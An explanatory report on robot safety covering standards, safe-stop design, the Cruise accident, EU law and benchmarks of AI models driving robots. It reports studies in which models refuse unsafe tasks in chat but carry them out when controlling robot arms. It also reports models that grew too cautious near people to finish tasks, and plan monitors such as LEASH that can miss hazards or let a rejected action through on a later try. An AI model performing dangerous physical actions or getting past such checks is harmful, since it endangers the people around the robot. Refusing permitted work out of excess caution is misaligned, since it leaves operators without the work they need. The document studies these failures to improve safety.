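Driverless cars are closer to aircraft in this respect. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it can require recalls. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same improperly towed pickup truck minutes apart because their software wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo updated its fleet over the following weeks and filed a recall in February 2024. When every car runs the same software, the same fault can quickly cause more crashes.

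Robot makers can collect much of this information automatically, since each robot can record its sensor data, software version and emergency stops. But other companies whose robots use the same base model will not learn of a fault unless somebody shares it. Logs also don't record everything people do. A worker tired of nuisance stops might bypass the light curtain, and the log would then show fewer stops, which would look like an improvement. A colleague could report the reason confidentially.

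Companies also have to decide how to use the recordings they collect. If the packing robot misses a worker in a dark apron and the company adds those images to the training data, the model will probably pass a replay of the incident, but that would be weak evidence that it will detect the next worker in dark clothes. The company could instead keep the original recording for testing and stage new scenes for training, with different people, clothes and lighting. It could also paint the wall at that bench white to make dark clothes easier to detect.

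## Robots that cannot simply stop and hazards no sensor limit captures

Factories already protect people from robot arms without relying on the program that moves the arms. The standard for this is ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition is the first full revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the arm, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, which the standard calls a robot cell once safeguards protect people from it.

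Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that scanners, light curtains or the arm's own safety functions can guard a robot cell instead of a fence. She chaired the ISO working group on industrial robots, and says the 2011 edition of the group's standard required only a few safety functions in the arm, while the new edition requires more than 20. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives default reliability levels for some safety functions of the whole installation, stated as a performance level (PL) or a safety integrity level (SIL).

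| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all dangerous movement when somebody presses a button | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Ends dangerous movement when a device such as a light curtain trips | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Holds the arm to 250 mm/s or less | PL d or SIL 2 |

Designers may choose a different level if they justify it with a fuller risk assessment. The emergency stop can have a lower grade because it is a backup. It helps only if somebody sees the danger and reaches the button in time.

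These functions work with any program because they rely on measurements of the arm rather than its commands. If the packing robot's model commands 1 m/s while the arm is restricted to reduced speed, a safety controller detects the excess speed from joint measurements and cuts the power. With the braking assumed earlier, the arm travels about 3 cm after a stop signal at 250 mm/s, compared with 25 cm at 1 m/s.

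The standard also lets an arm touch people if the contact is gentle enough. It sets separate limits for clamping a body part and for only pushing it aside, and it limits pressure as well as force. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg bag, puts 10 newtons on each square centimetre of skin if padding spreads it over 10 cm². If the same push comes through a 0.5 cm² box corner, the pressure is 20 times higher.

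The safe force therefore depends on what the gripper is holding. Part 2 accounts for this by assessing the arm together with its gripper, workpieces, task program and intended use. But a robot that picks up whatever people ask for has no fixed workpieces or task program. Its installer would have to keep sharp objects out of its reach, or set the force limit for the sharpest object it might pick up.

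### When cutting the power is dangerous

A robot that balances on legs or wheels falls over when it loses power, because it stays upright only by constantly correcting its position. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a falling 150-pound humanoid could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

For a rough estimate, treat the robot as a rigid rod of height h that tips over from its feet. Its head hits the floor at a speed of

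v = √(3gh)

where g is 9.8 m/s². A robot 1.7 m tall would hit the floor at 7.1 m/s, which is 28 times the reduced-speed limit for an arm. If it starts from rest with a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. In that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 2 m, so someone 3.6 m away when the power goes could be underneath when the robot lands. (A real robot would probably fold at the knees and hips and land more slowly.)

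Agility Robotics is working on a gentler stop for its humanoid, Digit. According to MIT Technology Review, the robot gets a set time to reach a safe state when, for example, a person comes too close. It might let go of its load and get down on all fours before shutting off.

A simple timer can enforce the deadline, but the robot needs working balance software to get down safely. That software is part of the safety function, and on many walking robots it is a trained model. The stop will fail if the balance software caused the emergency, or if the robot has already tilted too far to recover.

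Engineers can at least test this kind of stop, because each attempt takes seconds. By the 3/n rule, 300 descents without a harmful fall would show that no more than one in 100 goes wrong, which is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The tests would have to include wet floors, heavy loads and shoves about as often as they occur in the workplace.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that every humanoid the company has deployed works behind physical barriers when its movement or stability could endanger employees. The company wants its next model to share a space with people by keeping a safe distance from them. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes an objection to this approach: people want humanoids for tasks that involve touching things, so a robot that must never touch anything cannot do much.

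### The Cruise accident

A car stays upright without power, but it can cause a crash or block an ambulance if it stops in a traffic lane. Developers therefore program driverless cars to pull over after some kinds of trouble. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, this manoeuvre made an accident much worse.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull out of traffic and drove about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

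Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the accident for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had a view of her legs, but the software did not keep track of her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that the cars would stay still after a similar collision.

The pull-over was a safety measure, but choosing it correctly required knowing where the pedestrian was. The perception software had lost her, so the same error compromised both the car's ordinary driving and its fallback. A cruder rule would lock the brakes after any impact until a person had checked the car. It needs only an impact sensor and would have prevented the dragging. But it could also leave a car on a railway crossing after a minor bump, so designers would have to compare how often each situation arises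 and how much harm it does.

The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that no single response is safe for every machine. An immediate stop can be dangerous if a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone, as with the arm that pinned a worker's wrist.

### A standard for balancing robots

Existing standards leave out balancing robots in factories. According to BSI's notice of the proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

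Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. It still needs a wider vote and final approval, so publication before 2028 seems unlikely. A second part will cover how companies install these robots for particular jobs.

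Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the working group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and let manufacturers choose how to reach it. This makes sense while designs differ so much. One company might have its robot kneel, and another might keep it standing with its joints damped. But an inspector can check a required switch much more easily than a required result, and each maker will need its own evidence that its robot gets down safely.

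The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also does not cover the hazards of carrying loads such as acids and molten metal.

### Gentle movements that do harm

A hospital robot that hands a patient the wrong tablets could kill them while moving slowly and staying within every force limit. Researchers call this a semantic hazard, because the danger depends on what the objects are and how people will use them. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, gives the example that it is fine to pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

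Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0 to measure how well models recognise such dangers (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). They used US hospital injury reports to create 319 written scenes and 287 short videos, and also made 164 images with rules about a robot's physical limits. For example, a model might be told that each of the robot's arms can lift 10 kg, and then have to point to the objects the robot could safely pick up.

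| Task | Result for leading models of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, averaged over three large models |
| Judge the effect of an action on safety | 74% correct at best |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury, to within half a second | 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Obey a rule about the robot's physical limits | Broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

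The models contained a lot of general knowledge about injuries but were poor at applying the limits of a particular robot, especially the shape and type of its gripper. Smaller models, which can run on the robot itself, generally did worse. More reasoning time improved the results, but a robot may not have that time when it is about to drop something.

Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Parada describes another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain.

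But a model that refuses to explain a dangerous action in text can still carry it out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. When users asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73 percent of the time. When the models saw a simulated scene through cameras and directed the robot's grippers, they refused 19 percent of the time. Six of the models were also tested on a real robot, where they refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. When three of those six controlled the joints directly, they refused in 41 percent of 252 trials.

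One instruction was to put a lithium power bank into a pot of water. When the models were given a list of the objects and asked to describe their plan in text, they refused 68 times out of 70. They never refused when they had the same list and controlled the simulated arm, so a lack of information does not explain the difference.

In the transcripts from the real robot, models sometimes misidentified the object and sometimes identified it but did not work out what would happen. Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials, and attempted to pour in 18 of those 21. No model mentioned pressure, fire or explosion in any of the 174 runs where it complied with the burner instruction. Models rarely reconsidered once they had started, and only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through a task.

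The models were more careful when the danger was obvious. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a paper on the software used for these tests, reports that four of six models usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll. The tests used five instructions with one wording each, which is enough to show that a company should not count a model's refusals in chat as protection when the same model drives a robot, but too few to estimate how often a robot would do harm in ordinary use.

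*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on a wider set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones. In some tasks, the danger appeared partway through. For example, a cat jumped into a laundry basket while the robot was lifting a dumbbell to put there. Others required memory, as when the robot moved a hot pan and was then told to put it in someone's hands. The models' harm rates, which include dangerous actions that hurt nobody, such as carrying a knife over a person's hand, ranged from 9 to 77 percent.

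### What a check on the plan can guarantee

Zhu and colleagues also built LEASH, a system that checks a robot's plan at three points. It checks the instruction before the robot starts, then each proposed action, and separately any step that may be impossible to undo, such as pouring or opening the gripper. At each point, a fast model scores safety from 0 to 1 based on the camera images. The robot proceeds only if the score is above a set threshold.

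Speed was a problem at first because a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check and a task needed at least ten checks, which added more than three minutes. The specialised models are much faster. LEASH reduced harm for all six models it supervised, and four of them caused no harm on the real robot.

This is a useful improvement but weak evidence of a low failure rate. If a model ran each of the 13 real tasks once without harm, its true failure rate on similar tasks could still be about one in five. Repeating the same tasks would reveal little about new ones.

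The checks also use the same camera images and written safety policy as the model they supervise. If the policy does not cover a hazard, or a label faces away from the camera, the planner and all three checks may miss the danger. When LEASH rejects an action, the planner proposes another, so a dangerous action may eventually get through, as with any guard that checks repeated proposals.

Models can also be too cautious. Some handled a simulated scene smoothly but became so cautious around real people that they struggled to finish the task. Workers may switch off a safety check that keeps interrupting them.

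A robot needs both checks on its plans and physical limits, because neither can replace the other. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that text-based checks do not verify whether an action is within a robot's mechanical limits or suits its surroundings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a dependable controller cannot judge whether its goal is appropriate.

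Designers can sometimes turn a semantic hazard into a physical one. The hospital could keep its tablets in a locked dispenser that releases a dose only after a scanner reads the patient's wristband. The robot could still drop the tablets or deliver them late, but it could not choose the wrong ones. It could also carry them to the wrong patient, so a second scan at the bedside might have to unlock the container. These safeguards use barcodes and locks, which engineers can test separately from the model. A factory could similarly lock away compressed air and cleaning products. This is harder in a home, where people leave medicines, knives and bleach in different places every day.

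### Which layers depend on the model

Companies often call all of these measures guardrails. University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions whether that idea is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. The word can mislead because a steel guardrail on a road works the same way whether the driver is drunk or asleep, while a safety instruction in a model's prompt works only if the model understands and follows it.

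Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* groups its safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. The comparison is fair only if the layers have different weaknesses, which is doubtful for layers that use similar models. Google DeepMind's models can detect people and stop work, but the company says this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

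Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper* describes a supplier's design for humanoids that separates AI from the safety loop more strictly. Each motor drive monitors its own speed and torque limits, while a 3D system detects people and adjusts the safety zone to the area where the robot could fall. An AI model analyses the scene but stays outside the conventional safety loop.

| Layer | Described by | Does it work if the driving model is wrong? |
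|---|---|---|
| The driving model recognises danger and refuses | Google DeepMind | No, because it is the same model |
| Another model checks the plan | Zhu and colleagues | Sometimes, but it may share the error |
| Separate sensors detect people | Automate | Yes, if they share no cameras or software with the model |
| Motor drives limit speed and torque | Automate | Yes |
| The robot gets down before switching off | MIT Technology Review | Only if the balance software is separate and still works |
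| A barrier keeps people away | Agility Robotics | Yes |

An independent layer such as a strict torque limit could make a walking robot fall, because the robot may need a sudden burst of torque to catch itself when it stumbles. None of the independent layers in the table would stop the robot from handing over the wrong tablets. Only the two layers that rely on models address that hazard, which is why the locked dispenser is valuable.

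### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have an outside body assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This gives companies a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions, because a model that only packs boxes does not trigger the requirement.

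The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model whose weights stay fixed after training. The regulation also requires autonomous machines to stay within their defined task and movement space. A general-purpose robot's movement space is easy to define, but its task is hard to define if the robot is meant to do whatever the user asks.

Robot makers in the EU can use ISO 10218 to show that they comply with the current directive. The EU officially recognised the standard's 2025 edition on 7 September 2026, but under this directive, which is being replaced.

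An amendment has delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Home robots have weaker protection in much of the world. ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products and healthcare robots (ISO, 2025), and the draft for balancing robots covers only industrial sites. That leaves ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots such as mobile servants (ISO, 2014). ISO reports that a revision for service robots more generally had reached its final draft by June 2026.

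The revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the revision sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues that this is a problem because people and robots interact in complicated ways at home. The EU's machinery rules also cover consumer machines. In the United States, ordinary home robots can go on sale without agency approval, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a product proves dangerous.

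### Arguing safety without a fixed recipe

No standard lists the exact safeguards for a humanoid that delivers medicine, so its maker needs another way to justify them. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for vehicles without human drivers, offers one. It requires the developer to write an assurance case and lists many hazards and common mistakes for the case to address, but it does not prescribe particular sensors, tests or failure rates. Someone independent of the developer must assess the case, and the developer must keep checking its assumptions once the vehicle is in use.

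The medicine robot's safety case might include the claim that the robot cannot release the wrong tablets, supported by tests of the dispenser and scanners. Another claim might be that the robot will not fall on a patient, supported by hundreds of test descents and a limit on where it may walk. An assessor could then ask what happens if a patient is holding the robot's arm when it starts to kneel.

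This approach suits new machines because it does not assume that stopping is safe. But the case can only be as good as the questions people ask. A developer could have argued, with good evidence from ordinary crashes, that a car should pull over after a collision. That argument would have failed in San Francisco unless somebody had asked whether a person might be under the car.
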